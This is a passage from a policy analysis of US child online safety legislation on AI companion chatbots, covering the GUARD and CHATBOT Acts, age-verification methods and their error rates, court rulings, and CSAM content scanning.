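These limits are real, and EFF acknowledged that the original text contained some of them. It replied that because companies must re-verify their users periodically, they would have to either keep the sensitive data or collect it again. Companies could instead store only the result of the first check, but that would not by itself satisfy a requirement to verify the user again.

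EFF also objects that parents would have no say. It imagines a family that wants an isolated teenager to practise conversation with a chatbot, and a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. EFF writes that such families could face age checks before using these services. The bill is stricter than that, because once a check identifies a user as a minor, the company must refuse access to any companion, even if a parent gives permission. The bill also provides no appeal for adults wrongly classified as children.

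Hawley and his co-sponsors have made no concession on this point. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, lists "emotional companions" among the dangers from which the bill protects children, alongside sexual content and inducement to self-harm. This suggests that the relationship is itself the harm, in which case it makes sense to ban it rather than let parents consent to it. That premise looks weak in EFF's storyteller example but much stronger for a lonely teenager whom a chatbot encourages to confide in nobody else.

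The act lets the US attorney general seek fines, but a state attorney general who sues under it may obtain only an injunction, an order to stop. EFF's description of the fines as enforceable by both federal and state officials is therefore broader than the text. The possibility of state suits would still worry a small developer, but fifty states could not each demand $250,000 under this law.

The bill's opponents include civil-liberties groups and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. NetChoice called the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" before the committee vote, according to Roll Call.

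Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, formally reported the bill to the Senate on 11 May 2026. That allowed the full Senate to consider it, Duball wrote in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

### The CHATBOT Act

Ted Cruz, who had tried to save the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, introduced the CHATBOT Act on 28 April 2026, two days before the vote on the GUARD Act. His co-sponsors were the Republican John Curtis and the Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff. The four senators wanted to give parents control over chatbots without banning them. According to *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids AI Chatbot Use*, from Senator Curtis's office, some AI companies had used rewards, notifications and targeted advertising to keep adolescents engaged.

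As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a "family account" that a parent can control. A teenager from 13 to 17 could have an ordinary account, but the company would first have to notify a parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent". This term comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the 1998 law that requires such consent before websites collect personal information from children under 13. Parents could later withdraw their consent, and the company would then have to disable the account.

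A family account lets parents limit a child's time with the chatbot and turn off notifications, rewards, purchases and messages the child did not prompt. Parents can also decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child tells it. All these settings must start at the most protective level. Parents can see "a full record of the conversations and activity", use tools to analyse that record "at scale", and receive an alert when the child tries to get round a restriction.

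Family accounts are optional for teenagers, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) confirms that the safeguards on a teenager's ordinary account would stay fixed at their most protective level. A mother who wants to relax one of them, perhaps to let her 17-year-old receive notifications, would have to open a family account, which would also give her access to all his conversations. Even if she never read them, he would know that she could, and might hesitate to ask the chatbot about his sexuality or about trouble at home.

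In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026), Mullin objected that the bill imposes a single federal model of supervision on families with very different ideas about independence. EFF pointed out that a 17-year-old needs no parental permission to borrow a library book or type a question into Google. Cruz answers such objections by saying the bill puts "parents, not Big Tech" in charge. Both sides claim to defend parents, but Cruz would make every company provide the controls, while EFF would leave parents who want controls to choose a service that offers them.

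The bill sets no minimum period for keeping conversation records, so the archive that EFF expects to attract hackers would not have to be "permanent", as EFF calls it. The bill also restricts the use and retention of personal data that a company "voluntarily collects" to comply with the act. But a family account must include the conversation record, so a court might decide that the company did not collect it voluntarily and that these restrictions don't apply. As introduced, the bill has no clear security standard for the most sensitive information it requires companies to keep available.

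### Does the CHATBOT Act require age checks?

Section 7 states that nothing in the act requires a company to install "an age gating or age verification functionality" or to collect new data about anyone's age. A separate clause says companies need not demand government identification to confirm that an adult is a teenager's parent.

The difficulty is the bill's knowledge standard, which covers more than what a company actually knows. Regulators must ask whether "a reasonable and prudent person" would have known that the user was a minor. If a user mentioned her eighth-grade teacher and her thirteenth birthday party, the company could not claim ignorance just because she had ticked a box saying she was an adult.

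As with the KIDS Act, EFF expects companies to respond by checking ages despite the disclaimer. *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, similarly warned that adults would have to give up identifying information to prove they are not minors. Neither prediction is certain, because a company could instead treat users as teenagers when the evidence it already has suggests they are. That would spare most adults a document check, but the company would have to analyse their conversations for signs of age. The bill's text is thus less intrusive than the GUARD Act's, but it covers ordinary assistants as well as companions, so its indirect pressure to check ages could affect many more people.

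A less-discussed limit is that the bill as introduced covers only services that provide a chatbot "as [their] primary function". That clearly includes ChatGPT but may exclude a chatbot inside a social network or search engine, because the service's main function is something else. A teenager could therefore need a parent's consent to use ChatGPT but not to use a similar chatbot in an app she already has.

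The Senate Commerce Committee amended the bill and approved it by voice vote on 5 August 2026. According to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the amended bill requires companies to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. Companies must also refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the minor has a family account, notify the parents. Few bereaved parents would want to give up this provision, but to comply with it companies need software that recognises suicidal messages, which brings the bill closer to the automated monitoring that civil-liberties groups dislike.

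At the same session, the committee split 15 to 13 along party lines over the SCREEN Act, which would require age verification for sexually explicit material. Members who opposed that mandate accepted the CHATBOT Act, which states that it does not require age verification. That disclaimer may have helped the bill politically, even if companies end up checking ages anyway.

Liu reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026) that the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner organisations also criticised the committee's package. They said the bills extended some privacy protections to minors but set no enforceable AI rules on transparency, discrimination or personal data for people of all ages.

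### California, New York and Google

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in state legislatures in 2026. Two earlier chatbot bills in California took very different approaches to age.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring at-risk users to crisis services. That duty protects users of every age, so operators do not need to find out who is a minor.

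The operator has further duties only if it knows that a user is a minor. It must then tell the user that the chatbot is artificial, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. SB 243 doesn't require companies to find out a user's age, which is better for privacy but makes the law easier for minors to evade.

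On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have let companies offer companion chatbots to children only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. Newsom feared that such broad restrictions could unintentionally ban minors from using the chatbots at all. His worry has some merit, because developers can make harmful responses rare but can seldom rule them out. But a company that cannot make a companion safe for children may have no good reason to offer it to them.

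Common Sense Media then turned to the ballot, where it and OpenAI proposed rival measures before agreeing on a joint one in January 2026. AB 1064 would have required a company to show that a chatbot lacked certain dangerous capabilities before offering it to children. The joint measure would instead require the company to identify minors and give them a more restricted product. Most chatbot companies would probably find this easier, but civil-liberties groups have more reason to object to it, because age assurance affects adults too.

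New York legislators went further in June 2026, giving final passage to S 9051, which would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and fine them up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, NPR, 2026) reports that technology companies have also tried to draft state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. They could do this through a bill's definitions, since a clause like the "primary function" test in the CHATBOT Act could determine whether a state law covers a search engine's chatbot.

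Civil-liberties groups are in an awkward position because companies may want the same narrow definitions they do. A narrower definition usually means fewer age checks, which is why EFF welcomed the narrowing of the GUARD Act, but a company may want one so that its products escape safety rules altogether. Child-safety groups often want broader definitions. Fairplay and its co-signatories asked Hawley to strengthen the definition of a companion so that the bill would protect users from a wide array of chatbots.

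### Who endorsed what

The sponsors' own lists are the best evidence of support, but they need careful reading. *Support for the GUARD Act*, from Senator Hawley's office, has 66 entries, many of them anti-trafficking organisations. The list is undated, so it is unclear whether each supporter endorsed the October text, the April text or both. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* includes a statement from the Abundance Institute that praises a different bill, on government pressure over online speech. The institute is missing from the shorter list in the committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

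| Organisation | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Not listed | Endorsed |
| Encode AI | Not listed | Endorsed |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Endorsed | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute | Not listed | Not listed |
| National Center on Sexual Exploitation | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American Principles Project | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Institute for Family Studies | Endorsed | Not listed |
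| Common Sense Media | Not listed | Not listed |
| Fairplay | Welcomed it and asked for changes | Not listed |
| EFF | Opposed | Opposed |
| Fight for the Future | Opposed | Not listed |

"Not listed" means only that the organisation does not appear on the sponsors' lists. It may support the bill elsewhere, oppose it or have no position.

Fairplay's position is easy to mistake for an endorsement, but it and seven other groups requested three changes, and the April text clearly makes none of them. The text narrowed the definition of a companion instead of strengthening it, and it still has no general ban on features that maximise engagement. Its age checks still keep minors away from companions altogether, not only from their dangerous features. All Girls Allowed, which co-signed the request with Fairplay, nevertheless appears on Hawley's list, so at least one group evidently wanted a different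 bill but still supported this one.

Civil-liberties groups also disagree among themselves about chatbot rules. In August 2026 the Commerce Committee also advanced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit the use of their data for training. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) called the bill crucial, though EPIC regretted that senators had removed individuals' right to sue. EFF opposed the bill. It liked several of the limits on the use of chat logs but wanted them to protect adults too, and it objected to a clause that would let companies collect a known minor's data to identify "harm to users".

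The lists give little evidence that AI safety groups as a whole have adopted their partners' position on age verification. FLI signed the May 2026 letter to Trahan alongside the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, but that letter concerned preemption, and FLI is on neither list of supporters. The Alliance for Secure AI, however, endorsed the GUARD Act, which explicitly requires age verification in both versions. A civil-liberties group can reasonably hold that endorsement against the Alliance.

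ARI and Encode fall somewhere in between. ARI's president, Brad Carson, praised the CHATBOT Act for giving parents "meaningful tools", limiting risky design features and supporting research. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's co-executive director, called it a "smart, bipartisan step forward". Neither statement mentioned age checks, which the bill disclaims. But the bill's parental tools include access to everything a teenager has written, so by endorsing it ARI and Encode sided against EFF on parental access.

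They may also have had a tactical reason. Both organisations had campaigned against Cruz over the 2025 moratorium, and supporting a bill he cared about was a way to work with him on a different issue. But they have publicly given only child-safety reasons, which are enough to explain why an organisation that campaigns on current AI harms would support the bill.

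## What do age checks require, and do the objections to them hold?

The Alliance for Secure AI has endorsed a bill that requires age checks, and ARI and Encode have endorsed one that may push companies towards them. The risk to civil liberties depends on the kind of check. One company might ask for a photograph of a passport, another for a brief face scan, and a third for a one-word age signal from the user's phone. Several common objections to "age verification" apply to only some of these methods.

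### What does the user hand over?

The most familiar method is to upload a photograph of a driving licence or passport, usually with a selfie. Software reads the date of birth, checks for signs of forgery and compares the selfie with the photograph on the document, to stop a 15-year-old from using her father's licence. Many websites hire a specialist firm to do this. Until it deletes the file, the firm has the user's name, face, date of birth and document number, and it usually knows which website requested the check.

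The method shuts out people who have no current document. EFF adds that many people's current documents show outdated details, such as an old address. The greater worry is that documents will be stolen. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised an outside company that handled its customer support. Discord estimated that the attackers might have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. Even a service that seldom asks for documents can therefore accumulate enough of them to attract thieves.

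Supporters of age checks reply that the law can forbid companies from keeping the documents. The GUARD Act limits how long they may keep them, and the Texas pornography law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025 bars them from retaining identifying information. Such rules reduce the number of documents at risk, but they don't protect a file that an employee is still reviewing or one that a contractor forgot to delete.

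With face-based estimation, the user provides only an image. Software trained on photographs of people of known age estimates how old the face looks. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't need to identify the person or compare the image with a stored photograph. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a continuing series of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a company can delete the image as soon as it has the estimate, though the user has to trust it to do so. The method's obvious weakness is that some people look older or younger than they are.

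An app store or operating system can instead check a user's age once and share the result with every app. Texas's App Store Accountability Act works this way. Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas* reports that stores must verify ages by "commercially reasonable methods" and link each minor's account to a parent's. The parent must approve downloads and purchases. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*, the store sends developers an age range on request, and Apple and Google built interfaces for this purpose. A chatbot company might learn that a user is a teenager without seeing any document.

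Apple or Google would hold the underlying evidence. They already have many customers' names and payment cards, so those customers would lose little extra privacy, but someone who had set up a phone without giving real details would lose more. The signal fails when people share devices, because a child using her mother's tablet would be identified as an adult. It may also fail to reach a chatbot opened in a web browser. The store must still establish the user's age, perhaps with a document or a face scan, so this approach reduces the number of checks but doesn't eliminate them.

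A cryptographic proof of age is meant to reveal that a person is at least 18 and nothing else. Suppose a state motor-vehicle agency puts a digital licence on a woman's phone, with a digital signature that anyone can check but only the agency can produce. When she opens a companion chatbot, the company that runs it asks for proof of age. Her phone computes a *zero-knowledge proof* that it holds a licence with a valid agency signature and a date of birth at least 18 years ago. The company can check the proof but can't use it to work out her name, her birth date or the licence itself. The agency takes no part in the exchange, so it doesn't learn which chatbot she uses. If the phone creates a fresh proof each time, two companies comparing their records can't tell from the proofs that they have the same customer.

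This leaves almost nothing to steal from the chatbot company, but the woman still needed a licence. The privacy also makes cheating hard to spot, because if nobody can link one proof to another, an adult could let twenty teenagers use the same credential. A system can limit how many proofs each phone produces or require a fingerprint to unlock the credential, but neither measure stops a parent or older brother from helping a teenager pass the check.

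Users also depend on the app that runs the cryptography. NetChoice (2026), the technology trade group, told senators that security experts had hacked the European Union's new age-verification app in two minutes and found users' data at risk. NetChoice opposes age-check mandates and chose an example that supports its position. A badly built app doesn't show that the cryptography is flawed, but people have to rely on the apps available to them.

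### How often do checks get it wrong?

Software that estimates age from a person's face can mistake adults for minors and vice versa. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and its software classifies 5% of the adults as minors and 10% of the minors as adults. The software would send 50,000 adults to a document check and let 10,000 minors through.

The check also correctly flags 90,000 minors, so 50,000 of the 140,000 people it challenges, more than a third, are adults. On a service with as many adults but only 10,000 minors, it would challenge 50,000 adults and 9,000 minors, so about 85% of the people it asked for a document would be adults. A check therefore burdens more adults for each child it stops when children make up a smaller share of users.

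In the first example, the system requires a face scan from everyone, but 950,000 adults pass without showing a document, so it does not require ID from everyone. The other 50,000 adults end up in the same position as the Discord users who appealed.

Many British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are over 18, and age-check software can follow the same rule. A higher threshold catches more minors who look old for their age, but it also catches more young adults. Hanaoka and colleagues measured this trade-off on photographs from immigration offices. In August 2025 they published rates for one algorithm from Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, and the table applies those rates to the imaginary chatbot with 100,000 minors.

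| Software passes anyone who looks at least | Adults sent to another check | Minors let through |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 53,000 | 4,800 |
| 25 | 92,000 | 1,600 |
| 28 | 152,000 | 400 |
| 31 | 216,000 | 100 |

Raising the threshold from 22 to 31 keeps out another 4,700 minors and inconveniences another 163,000 adults. These numbers are only a guide, because the NIST measure is based on equal numbers of adults at every age from 18 to 71 and gives less weight to the youngest teenagers. A companion chatbot with many users in their early twenties would inconvenience a larger share of its adult users.

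Even a perfect estimator with a threshold of 25 would challenge everyone aged 18 to 24, or about 130,000 of the million adults. Yoti's algorithm challenged fewer because it judged some of them to be over 25, but overestimating ages also lets minors through. The burden on young adults comes mostly from the safety margin, which a company needs as long as the software makes mistakes.

The choice of software makes a great difference too. With a threshold of 25, the best of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 results wrongly passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds, averaged across both sexes and six regions of birth. The worst passed 52%. The best algorithms passed only about one in a thousand 14-year-olds. In May 2026 the lowest error rate at this threshold was 1.7%, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic,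 accuracy gains*. The two sets of results may cover different mixes of ages, so this isn't necessarily an improvement.

Error rates also differ between girls and boys, which averages don't show. Yoti's algorithm passed between 5% and 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, East Asia or Eastern Europe as at least 25, but no more than 2% of boys from the same regions. Most of the other algorithms showed a similar pattern. This error leaves girls with less protection than boys, so demographic bias should concern child-safety groups as well as the critics who usually raise it on behalf of adults who get locked out.

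The NIST tests probably overstate how well the technology would work in practice. Hanaoka and colleagues used photographs that officials had taken, and did not test makeup, disguises or repeated attempts. They also ran the algorithms on pictures that the artist Noah Kalina took of himself almost daily for years. The average error ranged from about 3 to 11 years, depending on the algorithm, and the estimates were nearly always too high. A 16-year-old who looks old for his age might likewise pass every time he tried. In a separate one-minute video, the estimates shifted as the subject smiled, frowned or removed his glasses, so a teenager who failed once might pass with another expression.

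### Why might a company check everyone without a mandate?

Error rates matter even under bills that say they don't require age checks, because liability can depend on what a company knows about a user's age. Under an actual-knowledge test, a company that never asks about age is fairly safe. If it runs a face scan and the software returns "probably 15", it has evidence it can't easily ignore. This gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages, so child-safety groups want to replace the test.

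A "should have known" test removes that reward, because what a user tells the chatbot can count against the company. The company has to decide how hard to look for signs of a user's age without knowing what a court will consider reasonable.

Checking everyone can then be the cheaper option. Suppose a check costs 50 cents, so that checking all 1.1 million users of the imaginary chatbot costs $550,000. If a regulator could seek $50,000 for each minor the company should have recognised, 11 cases would cost as much as the whole programme. Checks also give the company a better defence. If a 15-year-old fools a recognised age-checking product, the company can show that it took care, whereas if it relied on its own software to spot clues to age in conversations and missed her, it has to defend that software in court.

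A disclaimer such as the one in the CHATBOT Act only partly solves this problem. It should prevent a regulator from suing a company for having no age check, but not from suing over a particular minor whom the company should have recognised from other evidence. The company may install an age check anyway to avoid the second kind of lawsuit.

EFF's prediction is therefore sound for companies that hold a lot of revealing information, and companies that run companion chatbots hold more than most. It is weaker for a recipe website whose chatbot keeps no accounts or history, because the company has no information it could use to work out which users are 15. Child-safety groups can also reasonably reply that a company able to work out its users' ages for advertising should not be able to claim it didn't know a user was a child.

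### Do the checks keep minors out?

Australia has run the largest experiment with age checks so far. Since 10 December 2025, ten social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law lets each platform choose its own age checks.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, surveyed 436 adolescents before the ban and 408 of them again about three months after it began. More than 85% of participants under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. About two-thirds of those with their own accounts had met some kind of age check. The most common was a request to state their age, and the second most common was a request for a selfie. Between 15% and 19% reported using a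 fake account, and fewer used a private browser. Many children didn't need to get around age-checking technology, because the platforms had barely used it.

The study also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, who should differ in little except whether the law applies to them, and found no clear gap in social media use. But Barnes and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a modest one. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which is consistent with a small effect. *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026), from the researchers' own institution, the University of Newcastle, calls the results an early snapshot.

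Australia's online safety regulator similarly found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 using at least one restricted platform fell from almost 86% before the ban to just over 81% three months later, according to Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban*. The regulator blamed this mainly on platforms' failure to introduce effective checks. Platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, The Star's *‘A minute to get around it’* (2026) reported, but many young people said nobody had asked them to verify their age. The number of closed accounts is evidently a poor measure of how many children have stopped using a platform.

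Another survey, by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent young people's suicides, covered 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15. Of those who had previously used the restricted platforms, 61% still had at least one active account, according to ProPakistani's *Over 60% Australian Teens Are Still Using Social Media Despite The Ban* (2026). The foundation's chief executive, Andy Burrows, told Central FM that the ban had made no "meaningful difference" to the time teenagers spent on high-risk sites. Such criticism from a child-safety group suggests that child-safety and civil-liberties groups don't always take opposite sides on age limits.

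The Australian government has promised harsher penalties for platforms, Kukolja reported for NPR in *Study finds Australia's social media ban for children has barely affected access*. Stricter enforcement might well work better, since the weak results came from weak checks, but it would probably also mean more demands for documents. Face scans are poorly suited to an age limit of 16 because they are typically off by two or three years, enough to confuse a 15-year-old with a 17-year-old, and many teenagers have no driving licence to show instead. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes a dilemma in which the more accurate methods create greater privacy risks and many of the others are easy to evade.

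Britain has required robust age checks on pornography sites since July 2025. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, said in October 2025 that its British traffic had fallen by 77%. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that daily use of VPN apps, which can make a user appear to be in another country, more than doubled after the checks began and then fell part of the way back. These figures show that the checks changed people's behaviour, but not how many of those people were children rather than adults who disliked the check, or how many moved to sites that ignored the law. Aylo also campaigns for checks on devices instead of websites, so it benefits from showing how many visitors it has lost.

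Age checks may be harder to enforce on companion chatbots than on social media. A teenager who leaves Instagram for an obscure rival loses touch with her friends, whereas a simulated friend works just as well on a small foreign website. But a teenager who loses access to a companion chatbot also has less reason to return, because her classmates aren't there.

### What have American courts allowed?

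In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Texas could require websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual content harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that adults have a right to see such material but no right to see it without proving their age.

The central issue was how closely judges should examine the law. Under *strict scrutiny*, a government must show that its law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim, and few laws pass. The majority applied *intermediate scrutiny*, under which the law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that Texas was exercising its established power to keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied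 strict scrutiny because the law impeded adults' access to constitutionally protected speech.

The ruling depends on the kind of content. A state may keep sexually explicit material from children even when adults are entitled to it. It has no general power to keep other speech from them, and in 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. NetChoice relies on that case and calls the 2025 ruling narrow. It says it has won permanent injunctions against age-verification laws in Ohio, Arkansas and Louisiana.

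The litigation over Texas's app-store law tests how far the ruling extends, because the law covers nearly every kind of app. Its parental-consent rules exempt certain emergency services and college entrance exams. Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law in December 2025. He found that it likely violates the First Amendment, according to CCIA (2026), a technology trade group that is suing Texas.

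The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, lifted his order in late May 2026. Goldman objected in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that the court had at first given no reasons, which made the decision almost impossible to appeal. The American Principles Project, a conservative family group, celebrated the ruling in *Court Clears Path for Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2026) as a victory for parents who wanted more control over their children's digital lives.

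The Fifth Circuit gave its reasons on 4 June in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). It treated an app listing as a commercial offer, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Commercial speech gets weaker protection, so Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between its aim and its methods. The court thought that age verification and parental consent probably met that test. It also thought that Pitman had gone too far by blocking enforcement against everyone rather than only the parties who had sued.

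This reasoning is weakest in its treatment of adults. The court called the burden on app stores and developers minimal, but it never weighed what an adult gives up by proving her age before downloading a newspaper's app. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) reports that Texas had told a lower court that legislators wanted to keep minors from seeing "harmful" material. If that was the purpose, the law looks more like a restriction on what children may read than a rule about contracts. One of the three judges also agreed only with the result, not the reasoning.

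On 6 July, the Supreme Court refused to reinstate Pitman's order in a single sentence of its *Order List* (2026). Texas could therefore enforce the law while the appeal continued, with a hearing expected in August. The refusal doesn't mean the justices think the law is constitutional. In August 2025 they let Mississippi enforce an age-verification law for social media, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with that decision, wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

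For chatbots, the consequences depend on what a law restricts. An app-store law already affects companion apps, since a Texan under 18 needs a parent's approval to download one. A rule that keeps sexually explicit chatbots away from minors would have good support in *Free Speech Coalition*. A ban on all companion chatbots for minors, such as the one in the GUARD Act, would be harder to defend because it also covers lawful conversations about loneliness, grief or fiction. The Fifth Circuit's commercial-speech argument wouldn't help much either, because most of what a companion chatbot writes doesn't propose a transaction the way an app listing does.

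The government could argue that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that it was protected. If higher courts accept the government's argument, a companion ban would be much easier to uphold. Otherwise, users' right to receive information would still be an obstacle, and most existing cases on age checks would favour the challengers.

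Another Fifth Circuit ruling, from July 2026, may protect some companies from state laws. The court held that Section 230 overrides a Texas requirement that online services monitor and filter what minors can see, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026). But Section 230 concerns material provided by someone other than the service, and courts have not settled whether text written by a chatbot counts. Section 230 also could not prevent Congress from passing a later federal law such as the GUARD Act.

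### Which objections apply to every method?

Many arguments about age checks go wrong because one side is thinking of document uploads and the other of a cryptographic proof. The table separates the main objections by method.

| Objection | Document upload | Face estimation | App-store signal | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults have to undergo a check | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less often | Yes |
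| A breach could expose identities | Yes, the greatest risk | If the company keeps images | At the app store | Very little at the chatbot company |
| The chatbot company learns who the user is | Often | Not from the estimate | Not from the age range | No |
| People without ID lose access | Yes | If the software wrongly flags them | Depends on the store's checks | Usually |
| Minors can get round it | With another person's document | By looking older | With an adult's device or account | With an adult's phone |

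Only the first and last objections apply to all four methods. Child-safety groups reply to the first that adults already prove their age to buy alcohol. The comparison holds for a well-designed cryptographic proof, which reveals less than showing a bouncer a driving licence. EFF answers that a bouncer doesn't keep a copy, which is still a strong argument against document uploads. A check can also discourage people who misunderstand it. EFF expects many adults to give up a service rather than trust its verification system, and someone who wants to discuss a mental illness with a chatbot has good reason to be cautious, even if the method is in fact private.

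Supporters can say that a law is worth having even if some children evade it. The Fifth Circuit, quoting earlier Supreme Court decisions, similarly said that a state need not solve every part of a problem at once. It also cited a brief from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which described chatbots encouraging children towards self-harm inside apps that stores had presented as suitable for young teenagers. If a check prevents even a few such cases, many parents will think it worthwhile. But the case for checking every adult is weaker if most minors stay on the service anyway, as they did in Australia, where many never faced an effective check.

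Services can address the objection about people without ID by letting users choose between methods. A face scan would let most adults without documents through, though young adults it flagged as possibly underage would still need some other proof of age.

NetChoice and ITIF also complain that the GUARD Act takes decisions away from parents. This objection applies to the ban on companions, not to the age check, since the Texas law also verifies ages but then leaves the decision to a parent.

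A company could let everyone show their age with a cryptographic proof or a face scan, and ask for a document only if both failed. This would answer most of the objections about identity and breaches, but it would let through some minors whom a strict document check would stop. EFF would still oppose any law requiring this, but EPIC and Fairplay, which want limits on the data that age checks collect, would have less reason to oppose it.

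## How does content scanning divide child-safety and civil-liberties groups?

Content scanning examines what users write, store and send. Many of the same organisations take part in the disputes over scanning and age checks, but scanning leaves less room for compromise. A cryptographic proof can show that a user is over 18 without revealing anything else about them, but software has to examine a photograph to judge it.

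The main target of scanning is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which American statutes call child pornography.

### How does scanning work?

*Fingerprint matching* finds copies of known abuse images. After analysts confirm that a photograph shows abuse, software converts it into a short string of numbers called a hash. When a user uploads a file, the service computes its hash and compares it with a list of hashes of confirmed images. Programs such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA produce nearly the same hash after someone resizes or compresses a picture, so small edits don't prevent a match.

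A new abuse image has no hash on the list, so to find it a company needs a *classifier*, software trained on examples to score how likely an image is to show abuse. Other classifiers look for grooming, an adult's attempt to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. Generative AI has made classifiers more important, because people can now use it to produce abuse images that no analyst has seen. Thorn (2026), a charity that also sells scanning software to platforms, found in 2025 that 17% of young people knew a victim, creator or sharer of a deepfake nude of a child.

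End-to-end encryption blocks both methods on a company's servers, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt the message. *Client-side scanning* moves the check to the user's phone, where the app examines a photograph before encrypting it and can report a match. Apple announced a version of this in 2021 for photographs being uploaded to iCloud, but abandoned it the following year after security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected.

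Supporters say that client-side scanning leaves encryption intact, while EFF says it breaks encryption. The message is still encrypted in transit, but the sender can no longer assume that only the recipient will learn what it contained. Users also can't easily inspect the list of hashes that phones check images against. A government could order a company to add the hash of a banned political cartoon, and phones would then report that cartoon too.

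### Why would most of a classifier's alerts be false?

Suppose a service carries a billion messages, and one in a million is illegal. A classifier catches 90% of the 1,000 illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones. It produces 900 correct alerts and about a million false ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 is correct. For half its alerts to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one lawful message in a million.

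Fingerprint matching largely avoids this problem because the software looks for near-copies of listed images rather than judging what a picture shows. A family's new photograph of a child in the bath is not a copy of any listed image. The table assumes one false match in every ten billion files, and that half of the illegal messages contain known images. It also shows the results of using the classifier only on suspicious accounts, such as those of adults who message many children they don't know, assuming that one in a thousand messages from these accounts is illegal.

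| Method | Messages scanned | Illegal messages | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, all accounts | 1 billion | 1,000 | 900 | About 1 million |
| Classifier, suspicious accounts | 1 million | 1,000 | 900 | About 1,000 |
| Fingerprint matching, all accounts | 1 billion | 1,000 | 500 | 0.1 on average |

Fingerprint matching misses every new image, and if an analyst lists a lawful picture by mistake, every copy will trigger a false report. These problems are much smaller than a million false alerts. Applying the classifier only to suspicious accounts also helps a great deal, but the company first needs a fair way to decide which accounts are suspicious.

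Companies can have employees review alerts before reporting anyone. At 30 seconds per alert, reviewing the alerts from every billion messages would take more than 8,000 hours, and strangers would see about a million lawful private messages. Review can also fail. EPIC (2023), opposing an earlier version of the STOP CSAM Act, cited news stories about parents who had sent a doctor photos of their children. After Google's classifier flagged the photos, the parents were in trouble with the police, and Google kept their accounts locked even after the police concluded that the images were not CSAM.

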